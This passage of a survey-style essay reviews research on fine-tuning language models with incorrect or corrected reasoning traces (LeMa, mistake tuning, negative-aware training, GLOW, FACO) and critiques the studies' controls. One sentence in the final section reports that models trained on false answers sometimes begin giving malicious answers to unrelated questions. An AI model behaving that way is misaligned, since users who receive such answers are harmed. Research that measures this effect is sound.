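Corrections are longer than normal solutions, so An and colleagues also ran a comparison with equal numbers of training tokens. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2-70B scored 83.5 with LeMa and 82.1 without it, and LLaMA-2-13B scored 65.7 and 64.2. A gap of 1.4 points is about 18 of the 1,319 test questions. They also report the best of 20 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for each run, which inflates the scores both with and without LeMa. With equal training tokens, corrections probably do have a small benefit,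 since the gain recurs across models.

### Labels: mistake tuning and negative-aware training

Labelling solutions requires a way to tell right ones from wrong ones, but not a way to correct them. In *Can LLMs Learn from Previous Mistakes?*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2024) put a tag before each solution to mark it as a correct or incorrect rationale, a method they call mistake tuning.

In *Learning From Failure*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) put the label in the prompt instead. Their method, negative-aware training, is for agents, models that work through a task in several turns and can use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. GPT-3.5 attempted each training problem three times. Each attempt's prompt includes an instruction to generate a solution that answers the question "correctly" if the attempt succeeded, or "incorrectly" if it failed. In one failed attempt, the agent had to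 calculate Weng's earnings for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. It multiplied 50 by 60 by 12 and answered $36,000.

For a flawed solution to the clips problem, the three methods train on different text:

| Method | What the model receives | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| LeMa | The question and the solution that ends in 74 | The wrong step, an explanation and the corrected steps to 72 |
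| Mistake tuning | The question | The "incorrect rationale" tag, then the solution that ends in 74 |
| Negative-aware training | The question and a request for an incorrect solution | The solution that ends in 74 |

Unlike LeMa, both labelling methods do train the model to write 74. The label is supposed to confine the damage. Suppose a fraction $w$ of the solutions to a question $x$ are wrong. A model that fits unlabelled data perfectly will write solution $y$ with probability

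$$p(y\mid x)=(1-w)\,p(y\mid x,\text{right})+w\,p(y\mid x,\text{wrong})$$

If five in six of the training solutions are wrong and none are labeled, the model will be wrong five times in six. With labels, it learns the distributions of correct and wrong solutions separately. The developer then always asks for a correct solution, and the model draws only on the correct distribution. Inoculation prompting, which asks for an unwanted behavior during training so that it won't appear unasked later, relies on the same separation.

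The wording of the label hardly matters. Wang and colleagues tried "good" and "bad", the letters A and B, and two random strings. They also swapped the labels, so that "incorrect" marked the successful attempts. Average scores stayed between 63.2 and 64.0, and the random strings did best. The model apparently doesn't use the label's meaning and only needs a consistent signal that separates successful attempts from failed ones.

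The separation is incomplete, however, because the same parameters produce both kinds of solution. Among the mixed training attempts, 15.3% of tool calls had errors. When Wang and colleagues asked the trained models for correct solutions to GSM8K problems, the tool-call error rate was 3.6% for the model trained only on successes, 10.5% for the one also trained on unlabelled failures and 7.9% for the one also trained on labelled failures. Labelling therefore prevented some of the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice that of the model trained only on successes.

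### What the label adds

Tong and colleagues tested mistake tuning on two sizes of Flan-T5, using wrong solutions from Google's PaLM 2. The 780-million-parameter model's scores rose from 14.3 to 18.4 on GSM8K and from 42.8 to 49.0 on MathQA, a multiple-choice math test. The 3-billion-parameter model's scores rose from 23.8 to 24.3 on GSM8K and from 47.2 to 52.2 on MathQA.

They also report gains on AQuA, an algebra test, from 13.1 to 18.1 and from 17.8 to 21.0. But AQuA's questions have five options, so guessing would score about 20. They compared mistake tuning only with fine-tuning on correct solutions, not with the same mixture without tags, so the gains could come from the extra text.

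Their tags are also only as reliable as the source of the "correct" solutions. In the example they print from their dataset, the "correct" solution includes the claim that the Cimarron meridian, a surveying line in Oklahoma, runs across Europe, Africa and Asia.

Wang and colleagues ran the comparison without labels. The table gives average scores on four sets of school math problems. The last two columns are for models whose training data also included 10,000 failed attempts.

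| Model and number of successful attempts | Successes only | With unlabelled failures | With labelled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, 2,000 | 55.9 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, 5,000 | 64.2 | 65.0 | 67.4 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, 2,000 | 65.2 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, 5,000 | 70.8 | 69.1 | 71.3 |

Unlabelled failures produce 7.5 points of the largest gain, 8.7 points, so most of it is not due to the label. Part of the 7.5 points may come from longer training. With two passes over the data in batches of 64, the model trained on only the 2,000 successes gets about 62 updates, and the one trained on 12,000 attempts gets 375.

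The label itself adds between 1.2 and 2.5 points in these four settings. It matters most when there are many successes. With 5,000 successes, adding unlabelled failures made the 13-billion-parameter model worse, but adding labelled failures improved it by half a point.

A more detailed label may help a little more. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Wang and colleagues labeled nearly correct failures differently from bad ones. LLaMA-2-7B's share of exactly correct answers rose from 28.8% to 29.8%.

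### The error or the stronger model?

In all of these experiments, a stronger model wrote at least some of the training text. A weaker model may therefore improve because it imitates the stronger one, and the errors may contribute little.

GPT-4 writes both the corrected solutions and the explanations for LeMa. Both sets in the equal-size comparison contain the corrected solutions, so the difference between their results reflects the combined effect of the wrong solutions and the explanations. When An and colleagues left out the explanations, LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy fell significantly, whereas leaving out the location of the wrong step mattered less. The later version of the paper, *Can LLMs Learn From Mistakes?* (An, Ma and colleagues, 2024), also credits the explanations.

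LeMa lacks a control in which GPT-4 writes comments of the same length on correct solutions, for example by explaining why each step is valid. If a model trained on those comments did as well as one trained with LeMa, the benefit would come from GPT-4's commentary and not from the errors.

LeMa also needs a corrector that is better than the models whose errors it corrects. An and colleagues read 20 corrections by GPT-3.5 and judged nearly half poor. When GPT-4 corrected wrong solutions to MATH problems, it reached the right answer for 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's solutions but only 8.0% of its own, which came from harder problems. Today's models would do far better on the same problems, but a developer training the strongest model still has no stronger model to write the corrections.

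The stronger model's influence is even clearer with labels. Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's failed attempts with 10,000 from a fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, the same kind of model they were training. The average fell despite the labels, from 55.9 to 52.7 with 2,000 successes and from 64.2 to 58.0 with 5,000.

The model seems to have learned from the sound parts of GPT-3.5's attempts. If it had learned from the errors as errors, attempts by a similar model should have been useful, because they contain mistakes it is likely to make. Wang and colleagues found more evidence for this explanation when they tested how well the model predicted successful attempts it hadn't trained on. Its predictions improved as they added GPT-3.5's failures to the training data, much as they did with more successes, although the effect leveled off.

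The same problem affects a comparison in the 2025 version of their work. *NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 55.9 on the math problems for negative-aware training, against 49.6 for DPO and 51.1 for PPO, a reinforcement learning method. But under DPO and PPO the model received only questions and answers and had to produce its own attempts, while under negative-aware training it also had GPT-3.5's reasoning to imitate. Training on the failures with the same reasoning but no labels reached 54.9.

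### Wrong steps and retractions during pretraining

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained small models from scratch on math problems written by a program, without using a stronger model. The program also inserted the errors and supplied the correct next step.

Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school's film studios. To keep the arithmetic easy, all numbers wrap around at 23, so 17 + 13 is 7. The usual mistake is to start calculating a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

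The program inserts exactly this mistake. At the start of each step, with a set probability, it names a quantity that the model can't compute yet, followed by a special token that means "go back". The correct step comes next. In the clips problem, the text would begin to define the total, retract that, and define the May sales. The program can insert several errors in a row, so at a rate $r$ the average number of errors before each step is

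$$r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{r}{1-r}$$

That is 0.25 at a rate of 0.2, and 1 at a rate of 0.5.

Ye and colleagues tried error rates from 0.01 to 0.5 and kept the number of training tokens the same, so training data with more errors contained fewer problems. The last column below covers one set of problems that take 23 operations to solve, while the training problems took at most 15.

| Error rate in pretraining | Average accuracy over all tests | Accuracy on 23-operation problems |
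|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8 | 78.3 |
| 0.05 | 93.3 | 78.8 |
| 0.1 | 94.9 | 81.7 |
| 0.2 | 96.2 | 88.3 |
| 0.4 | 96.4 | 90.2 |
| 0.5 | 97.5 | 94.5 |

This is the best evidence that errors with corrections are useful in themselves. Both sets contain the same kind of correct steps, so the gain has to come from the wrong starts and retractions. These show which quantities cannot be computed yet, which error-free solutions leave implicit.

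The training loss included the wrong starts, yet the models rarely copied them. At an error rate of 0.2, they retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average. This is because the errors are usually spread over many possible wrong quantities, while there are few right ones. Suppose there are eight wrong quantities and two right ones, and the error rate is 0.5. Each wrong quantity then has a probability of 0.0625 and each right one 0.25, so a model that picks the most likely option will pick a right one. Leaving the wrong starts out of the loss made almost no difference to accuracy. At the highest error rate, accuracy was 97.7% without them and 97.5% with them.

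Fine-tuning was much less successful. Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on error-free solutions and trained it on data with an error rate of 0.2, adjusting only a small set of added parameters. Average accuracy was between 85.2 and 92.9, depending on the number of added parameters and whether the loss included the wrong starts. The model had started at 91.8, and pretraining on the same kind of data reached 96.2. Ye and colleagues suggest that recovering from an error requires different internal computations, and that a small adjustment can't provide them.

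The paper concludes that developers shouldn't use fine-tuning to teach error correction, but its results are less absolute. Fine-tuning all of the parameters raised accuracy to 96.9, though it took as many tokens as the original pretraining.

An and colleagues found a similar limit with LeMa. On the original MATH questions, fine-tuning a small set of parameters worked about as well as fine-tuning all of them. When they generated corrections for many more questions, results improved substantially with full fine-tuning but only slightly with the small set.

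Real solutions don't come with a program that tracks every dependency, so Ye and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which inserts a quantity from later in the same solution too early and then retracts it. Some of these insertions are not errors, since the quantity may already be computable. At a rate of 0.1, the average was 95.5, close to the result with genuine errors. At 0.5 it fell to 74.6, while genuine errors at that rate gave the best result. Developers can apparently use imprecise errors, but only in small amounts.

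These problems are much more regular than real mathematics, with a single kind of mistake and an unambiguous fix. A general model can also make errors of fact, arithmetic or interpretation, and training it to retract one kind of error may teach it little about retracting the others.

### Newer methods

Two methods from 2025 continue LeMa's approach. LEMMA, by Pan and colleagues, trains the model on a wrong solution followed by a short reflection and then a correct solution. Critique fine-tuning trains the model to critique given answers instead of writing solutions. Di and colleagues place LEMMA among methods in which a teacher rewrites or corrects wrong solutions, so the question of what the teacher contributes also applies to LEMMA.

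*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) uses the model's own errors and doesn't need explanations of them. It addresses a weakness of GRPO, which provides no training signal when every answer in a group is correct. If a model solves the clips problem 95% of the time, all eight answers in a group will be correct about two-thirds of the time.

The method takes one of the rare wrong answers and cuts it off at nine points, from 10% to 90% of its length. It puts each beginning in the prompt and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. It selects the beginning whose success rate is closest to a chosen target and runs GRPO from there. If the target is 50%, fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers will be all correct or all wrong. As in LeMa, the bad start is part of the prompt, and the model is rewarded for recovering from it.

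Among the methods that use agents' failures, *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) is closest to LeMa. A separate checker reports whether a failed attempt was unsafe, unhelpful or too quick to refuse, and a language model uses the report to write a corrected attempt.

*AgentHER* (2026) changes the task instead of the attempt. It looks for a goal that the failed attempt did achieve and pairs the two as a successful example. Similarly, a wrong answer of 24 for Natalia's total would be correct for her May sales. Two language models must both confidently classify the attempt as meeting the new goal, and the agent's observations must support every fact in that goal.

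A failed attempt needs no correction if the model is learning to predict consequences, because the record of what happened after an action is accurate even if the action was a bad choice. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) trains a model to predict what will happen after an agent's action. Its data comes from about 4,000 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at science tasks and website tasks, including the failures.

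## Imitating incorrect reasoning as it stands

Some researchers fine-tune models on incorrect reasoning traces with no labels, corrections or better answers for comparison, and report that the models reason better afterward. They doubt that a model needs to know which training solutions are wrong, and labels and corrections are useful only if it does.

They argue that most of a wrong solution is usually right. In the clips solution that ends in 74, for example, the only mistake is the 26. Fine-tuning applies the same loss to every token, so most of the training signal comes from correct steps. The mistakes also vary from problem to problem, while the habit of breaking a problem into steps recurs throughout the data. A model should therefore learn this habit much more strongly than any particular mistake.

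Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, describe a set of traces as a mixture:

$$P_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)=\lambda\,P_c(y\mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,P_e(y\mid x)$$

$P_c$ is the distribution of correct reasoning steps for problem $x$, $P_e$ is the distribution of incorrect ones, and $\lambda$ is the share of steps that are correct. A trace with a wrong final answer can have a $\lambda$ close to 1, and even a higher $\lambda$ than a trace with the right answer. If this account is correct, training on incorrect traces should help when few of their steps are wrong and hurt when most are.

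An early result is harder to explain this way. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) used puzzles in which every person either always lies or always tells the truth. The researchers flipped at least one person's role in the correct answer to each training puzzle, and included no reasoning steps. Llama3-8B still got better at new puzzles, and the paper suggests that it learned from the roles left correct. But if every number of flips from one to five is equally likely in a five-person puzzle, each role is wrong 60% of the time, so the correct roles can't be the whole explanation.

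However, imitation did worse than PNS in Di and colleagues' own tests, and other researchers have found that imitating wrong final answers does harm.

### Incorrect traces and human-written solutions

Chandra and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B-IT, a 27-billion-parameter model, write 64 solutions to each training problem. They sorted the solutions by whether the final answer was correct and, where possible, randomly picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the correct solutions, the incorrect solutions, or the human-written solutions that come with every benchmark except Countdown, a number puzzle.

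| Test | Model | Human-written | Incorrect traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 43 | 49 |
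| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 18 | 34 |

Gemma and Llama scored higher after training on incorrect traces than after training on human-written solutions in every test that compared the two. Chandra and colleagues repeated the Gemma runs on MATH with five random seeds. The averages were 16.2 for human solutions, 18.3 for incorrect traces and 22.3 for correct ones, so the two-point advantage over human solutions is probably real. Qwen2.5-1.5B didn't benefit on mathematics, where it already solved 53% of MATH and 69% of GSM8K before training.

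However, the human solutions are a weak baseline. Llama-3.1-8B scores 19 on MATH and 39 on GSM8K after training on them, and it gets the same scores without fine-tuning if the prompt includes four worked examples. The table also gives the best result from each setup. Averaged over all runs, Llama scored 15 on MATH with incorrect traces and 17 with human solutions, which reverses the order in the table.

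Correct traces are a fairer comparison because the same model wrote both sets. On GSM8K, training on incorrect traces worked about as well as training on correct ones, though each set had only 594 examples because Gemma-2-27B-IT rarely failed there. Training on incorrect traces gave worse results on MBPP for all three models, and scores 16 to 20 points lower on Countdown.

In Countdown, the model has to reach a target by using each of the given numbers once. With 50, 42, 63 and 86, it can reach 57 as 86 − 50 + 63 − 42. One incorrect trace ends with 86 − 42 + 50 − 63, which is 31. Solving such a puzzle mostly requires searching, and a failed trace doesn't show what a successful search looks like. The models still learned something from the incorrect traces, since they scored 5 to 10 points higher than untrained models given four worked examples.

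Chandra and colleagues think generated traces also help because they resemble what the student model would write itself. Gemma-2-2B's loss at the start of training was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on correct traces and 0.58 on incorrect ones. To test this explanation, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT reword the human MATH solutions without changing the steps. Training on the reworded solutions raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 17 to 20. Gemma-2-9B's score rose from 30 to 37, higher than with correct traces (34) or incorrect ones (32).

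The rewording evidently helped, but perhaps not for the proposed reason. It lowered the text's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) only from 4.00 to 3.87. In the paper's example, the reworded solution, unlike the human one, ends with the exact sentence the test prompt asks for, so some of the gain may come from learning the answer format.

### Better results outside mathematics

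In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that incorrect traces can be better than correct ones from the same source. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the mathematics dataset OpenMathReasoning, then trained five models on the correct traces, an equal number of incorrect traces, or both sets together. The general reasoning score below is the average of MMLU, BBH and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

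| Model | Math, correct traces | Math, incorrect traces | General, before | General, correct traces | General, incorrect traces | General, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.6 | 37.2 | 24.1 | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5 | 53.5 | 44.5 | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.2 | 63.8 | 53.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 74.1 | 55.6 | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 |
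| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 |

Qwen2.5-7B did equally well on mathematics whether it was trained on correct or incorrect traces, but its general reasoning score was 14.8 points higher with incorrect ones. The other models had gaps of 10 to 14 points. Training on both sets worked about as well as training on incorrect traces alone, so the correct traces did no damage but seem to lack something that the incorrect ones have.

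Most of the mathematics traces that Tian and colleagues counted as incorrect may have been right, by their own classification. They counted a trace as incorrect if its final answer didn't match the reference answer, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro assign each incorrect trace a type of error. It put 2,599 of the 3,660 mathematics traces, or 71%, under "Evaluation System Errors". The prompt lists two subtypes for this category, a wrong reference answer and a failure to parse a correct answer.

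The 71% is approximate, because Gemini can misjudge a solution and the prompt had no option for "no error found". Even so, it means the experiment compares traces that the checker accepted with traces that it rejected, and only 1,061 of the rejected traces have a label that points to a mistake by the model. Comparing a model trained on only those 1,061 traces with one trained on 1,061 correct traces would be a cleaner test.

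Tian and colleagues also trained models on traces for MMLU questions, where the share of evaluation errors was only 23%. The benefit outside the training domain was much smaller with these traces. Models trained on incorrect traces scored 2.0 points higher in mathematics on average than those trained on correct ones, and the two largest models gained nothing. For Qwen2.5-7B the advantage was 3.6 points, but 2.5 of those come from solving four more problems on AMC, a 40-problem competition test. The two training sets differ in ways other than label reliability, but it is suspicious that the large gains appear where the labels are least reliable.

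Answer format could also explain part of the gap. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and guessing would get about 10%. The scoring program evidently failed to find an answer in most of its responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between training on correct and incorrect traces was also widest on MMLU-Pro, at 21 points. The correct set contains only answers in a form the checker could match. If the rejected traces had answers in more varied forms, training on them might have helped a model answer multiple-choice questions in a form the scoring program could read. The share of unreadable answers after each kind of training would show whether this happened.

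### Proposed causes and GLOW

Tian and colleagues offer three explanations for the benefit. One is that the incorrect traces are more varied, since they cover nine types of error with 22 subtypes, while correct solutions tend to follow similar patterns. But they classified only the incorrect traces, by type of error, which doesn't measure how varied the correct ones are.

Another explanation is that incorrect traces are harder to overfit. Tian and colleagues trained for 20 epochs, or full passes over the data. The loss on correct traces dropped abruptly at the start of each epoch, a sign that the model was memorizing them. The loss on incorrect traces fell more gradually.

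They also found that training on incorrect traces leaves a model less certain about its next token. They measured this by the entropy

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. When the trained models solved mathematics problems, the average entropy of their reasoning was 0.75 after correct traces and 1.01 after incorrect ones. The second group also wrote "maybe", "wait" and "but" more often. Tian and colleagues think such models explore more possibilities before they settle on an answer.

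Problem difficulty could instead explain all of these effects. A model fails more often on hard problems, and its reasoning on them is probably more hesitant and harder to memorize. Tian and colleagues describe matching the two sets in size but not by problem, so the incorrect set probably contains harder problems.

They used the difference in how fast the losses fall to design a training method called GLOW, for gain-based loss weighting. It trains on all traces, right or wrong, and gives more weight to those on which the model has stopped improving. If $\ell_i^{(t)}$ is the loss on trace $i$ in epoch $t$, the weight is

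$$w_i^{(t)}=\alpha\left(1-\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_i^{(t)}\big)\right),\qquad \Delta_i^{(t)}=\ell_i^{(t-1)}-\ell_i^{(t)}$$

In the first epoch every weight is 1. The number $\alpha$ scales the weights, and $\beta$ controls how sharply they respond to progress. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=12$, a trace whose loss fell by 0.2 since the previous epoch gets a weight of 0.08, and one whose loss fell by only 0.02 gets 0.44. A trace whose loss went up gets more than 0.5.

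GLOW doesn't use the final answers, but it gives incorrect traces more weight early in training. In some early epochs, they made up 75% to 80% of the most heavily weighted traces. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture, GLOW raised Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score from 52.7 to 55.2 and its general reasoning score from 65.6 to 67.3. All five models improved in every group of tests. After further training with GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was 76.5 with GLOW and 72.8 without it.

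This is fairly consistent evidence for the weighting. It doesn't show that errors are useful, because both methods train on the same traces. GLOW might work just as well on a set of correct traces with a wide range of difficulty.

### Nearly the same gain from wrong answers

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, giving 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They fine-tuned four models on each set and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks and on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

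| Model | Math, before | Math, correct traces | Math, incorrect traces | LiveCodeBench, before | LiveCodeBench, correct traces | LiveCodeBench, incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 | 8.9 | 13.8 | 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 | 19.8 | 29.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 5.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 | 17.7 | 21.5 | 21.3 |

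Yu and colleagues calculate that models trained on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of those trained on correct ones. The models had some of that accuracy before training, so comparing the improvements is more informative. Training on incorrect traces produced 94.7% of the improvement that correct traces did, although the figure for Llama was only 79% with the ordinary loss shown here. The incorrect set was also 16% larger, which may have helped slightly.

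The result was similar in several variations. On a newer version of LiveCodeBench, the four models averaged 16.6 with correct traces and 16.9 with incorrect ones. When a model from another family, Gemma3-12B-it, wrote the traces, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 38.5 and 38.4 on mathematics, respectively. The difference was a little larger, 46.5 against 44.4, when Qwen3-4B wrote much longer traces in its "thinking" mode.

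Yu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training mainly teaches a model to organize what it already knows into step-by-step reasoning. Models became much better at programming after training on mathematics, which fits that view. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on correct traces for problems it could already solve at least seven times in eight. Its scores improved about as much as with randomly chosen problems, so the gains can't depend on learning new answers.

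They also tested models on the problems whose incorrect solutions the models had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, close to the 36.4% reached with correct traces, whereas memorizing the wrong answers should have lowered it. But this test is unlikely to detect memorization, because a problem can have up to 16 wrong solutions with several different answers, so there may be no single wrong answer to memorize.

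Yu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their incorrect traces are nearly correct. Their example is a long product of fractions in which almost everything cancels, leaving 502. The incorrect trace starts one fraction too late and gets 503/2, but it cancels the terms correctly. They limit their conclusion to small, local errors of this kind.

### Is the benefit just more data?

Adding incorrect traces to a small set of correct ones can improve a model's mathematics scores. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct traces, then on the same 512 with five times as many incorrect ones, and the average score rose from 20.4 to 26.4.

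Training ran for 15 epochs in both cases, in batches of 128, so the model received 60 updates on the small set and 360 on the mixture, which also had six times as many different traces. A fair test of whether the errors matter would compare the mixture with 3,072 correct traces, and with the original 512 traces repeated until the model had received 360 updates.

The other results suggest that most of the gain comes from having more data. The same model scored 26.5 after training on all 22,222 correct traces and 25.9 after training on all the incorrect ones, so 26.4 is close to what it reaches with plenty of data of either kind. The benefit of adding incorrect traces also shrank as the number of correct ones grew, as it would if the model needed more examples. The extra data still matters in practice, because generated solutions to hard problems are often wrong, and discarding them may leave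 too little to train on.

*Hint Tuning* (2026) has the same complication. Training on all 1,000 traces led to scores of 50.0% on AIME 2025 and 53.3% on HMMT 2025, two mathematics competitions. Training on only the 421 traces with correct answers led to 43.3% and 33.3%. However, the full set is more than twice as large and includes long attempts at difficult problems, most of which were removed by filtering for correct answers.

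### What happens with deliberate errors

Nearly all of these experiments use errors that a model made while trying to answer correctly. Injected errors can be much worse. In an extreme case, Chandra and colleagues told Gemma-2-27B-IT to write solutions in which every step uses invented formulas and incorrect reasoning, and kept those that reached a wrong answer.

In one problem, 32 gallons of lemonade take 24 lemons, and the task is to find how many lemons 4 gallons take. The correct answer is 3. The flawed solution multiplies the ratio of lemons to gallons by the square root of 24, later divides by the cube root of 4, and gets 9.26. Chandra and colleagues mixed such solutions with correct traces and fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the mixture.

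| Training data | MATH score |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Correct traces | 23 |
| Incorrect traces from normal attempts | 19 |
| 25% deliberately flawed | 18 |
| 50% deliberately flawed | 14 |
| 75% deliberately flawed | 12 |
| 100% deliberately flawed | 8 |

Training on flawed solutions alone made the model worse, while training on incorrect traces from normal attempts raised its score by seven points. The same model wrote both sets, every final answer in both was wrong, and the starting losses were almost identical, at 0.59 and 0.58. The difference in results must therefore come mainly from the reasoning, as the mixture formula predicts. This result also limits the paper's claim that similarity to the model's own writing can matter more than correctness, because similarity didn't help when the steps were nonsense.

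A small manual check is consistent with this. Of ten incorrect traces by Gemma-2-27B-IT, six had only minor problems. Of ten traces with correct answers, four had faulty reasoning, including one that counted the same combinations of school courses three times but still reached the right total. The final answer is therefore only a rough guide to whether the reasoning is sound, which helps explain why correct and incorrect traces often work almost equally well.

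Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argued earlier, in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, that the structure of a reasoning trace matters and its content hardly matters. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions, which raised its average on four mathematics benchmarks from 56.7 to 66.3. Training on solutions with wrong answers produced about two-thirds of that gain, for an average of 63.1. When they replaced 70% of the digits in correct solutions with random ones, the average was still 62.0. Shuffling the reasoning steps, which breaks the structure but keeps the content of each step, lowered the average to 56.1, slightly below the model's score before training.

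But when every digit was randomized, the average fell to 2.7, so content does matter. The model probably tolerated partial corruption because the errors were spread over many options, which is also why Ye and colleagues' models rarely copied wrong starts. A random digit matches the original one time in ten, so at 70% corruption the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. At 100%, all ten digits are equally likely, and the model can't learn which one is right. This protection would disappear if the injector made the same mistake every time.

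Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) come closest to testing plain imitation on deliberately inserted errors of known types in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*. They sorted the mistakes of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, into six types, such as a calculation error, a wrong operator or a forgotten step. A program then inserted one type of mistake into human-written GSM8K solutions and carried its consequences through to the end, much as 26 leads to 74 in the clips problem. In some versions, the program changed only the reasoning or only the final answer.

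After fine-tuning on uncorrupted solutions, the model solved 43.6% of test problems within two attempts. When every solution was corrupted, the average across all versions was 13.8%, and the worst version scored almost zero. This is far more harm than Yu and colleagues found. One likely reason is that GSM8K solutions have only a few steps, so one error and its consequences can make most of the solution wrong.

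Further training with GRPO brought accuracy back to about 60% at every level of corruption, and even the worst version ended only 1.8 points below the model that started from uncorrupted solutions. GRPO without prior fine-tuning reached 35.0%. Misra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on only eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, and then ran GRPO. The model reached 69.3%, higher than after fine-tuning on the full set of correct solutions.

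Misra and colleagues conclude that the model learns the form of a solution from fine-tuning and the reasoning from reinforcement learning. That seems right for this model and dataset. However, after training on the corrupted examples, the model was rewarded through GRPO for correct answers to more than 7,000 problems, so it had reliable feedback on which answers were correct. The examples with wrong sums were useful because they showed the layout, and the best result from examples with correct sums was about the same.

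The argument from form is much weaker for facts. A wrong solution to a word problem can still demonstrate a sound method, but a sentence that puts a conference in Singapore instead of Bangkok contains no method to learn. None of these studies trains a model on false facts and then tests it on the true ones. The nearest evidence comes from Tian and colleagues' models trained on MMLU questions, which test a good deal of knowledge. After training on incorrect traces, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.2 on MMLU and 45.8 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 73.4 and 53.2 after training on correct ones. Even in this dataset, Gemini labeled only 199 of the 8,697 incorrect traces as errors of knowledge.

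## The case for keeping flawed answers out

Several research groups have fine-tuned models on false answers to measure the damage, and their results are the best argument for discarding such answers. The groups report that the models become less accurate and that some also start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to the training data.

### False explanations in measured amounts

*Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024) reports an early test on models that are now old. Cho collected about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. For each multiple-choice question, ChatGPT wrote one explanation of the correct answer and another supporting a randomly chosen wrong option. Programming tasks have no options, so Cho used the answer to a different task as the wrong one. The dataset is called FACO, for "falsity-controllable", because a developer can set the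 exact share of false answers.

Cho fine-tuned two models with 13 billion parameters on versions of this data. The table gives LLaMA 2's scores.

| Test | Before training | 0% false | 25% false | 50% false | 75% false | 100% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 55.1 | 57.5 | 54.4 | 52.7 | 49.3 | 19.7 |
| ARC (school science) | 56.1 | 52.3 | 47.4 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 43.9 |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 26.9 | 32.9 | 32.0 | 29.3 | 24.5 | 23.3 |
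| PIQA (physical common sense) | 80.9 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 77.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 13.3 | 13.8 | 12.6 | 10.7 | 7.6 | 10.8 |
| Average of all tests | 56.2 | 57.0 | 55.8 | 54.1 | 51.1 | 45.7 |

The MMLU score fell by 8 points as the share of false answers rose to 75%, then by almost 30 more when every answer was false. This is probably because the correct option remains the most common one until the false share reaches 75%. If a share $f$ of the answers to four-option questions is false, the correct option appears with frequency $1-f$ and each wrong option with frequency $f/3$. At 50%, the correct option is three times as common as any single wrong one. At 75%, all four are equally common, and at 100% the correct option never appears.

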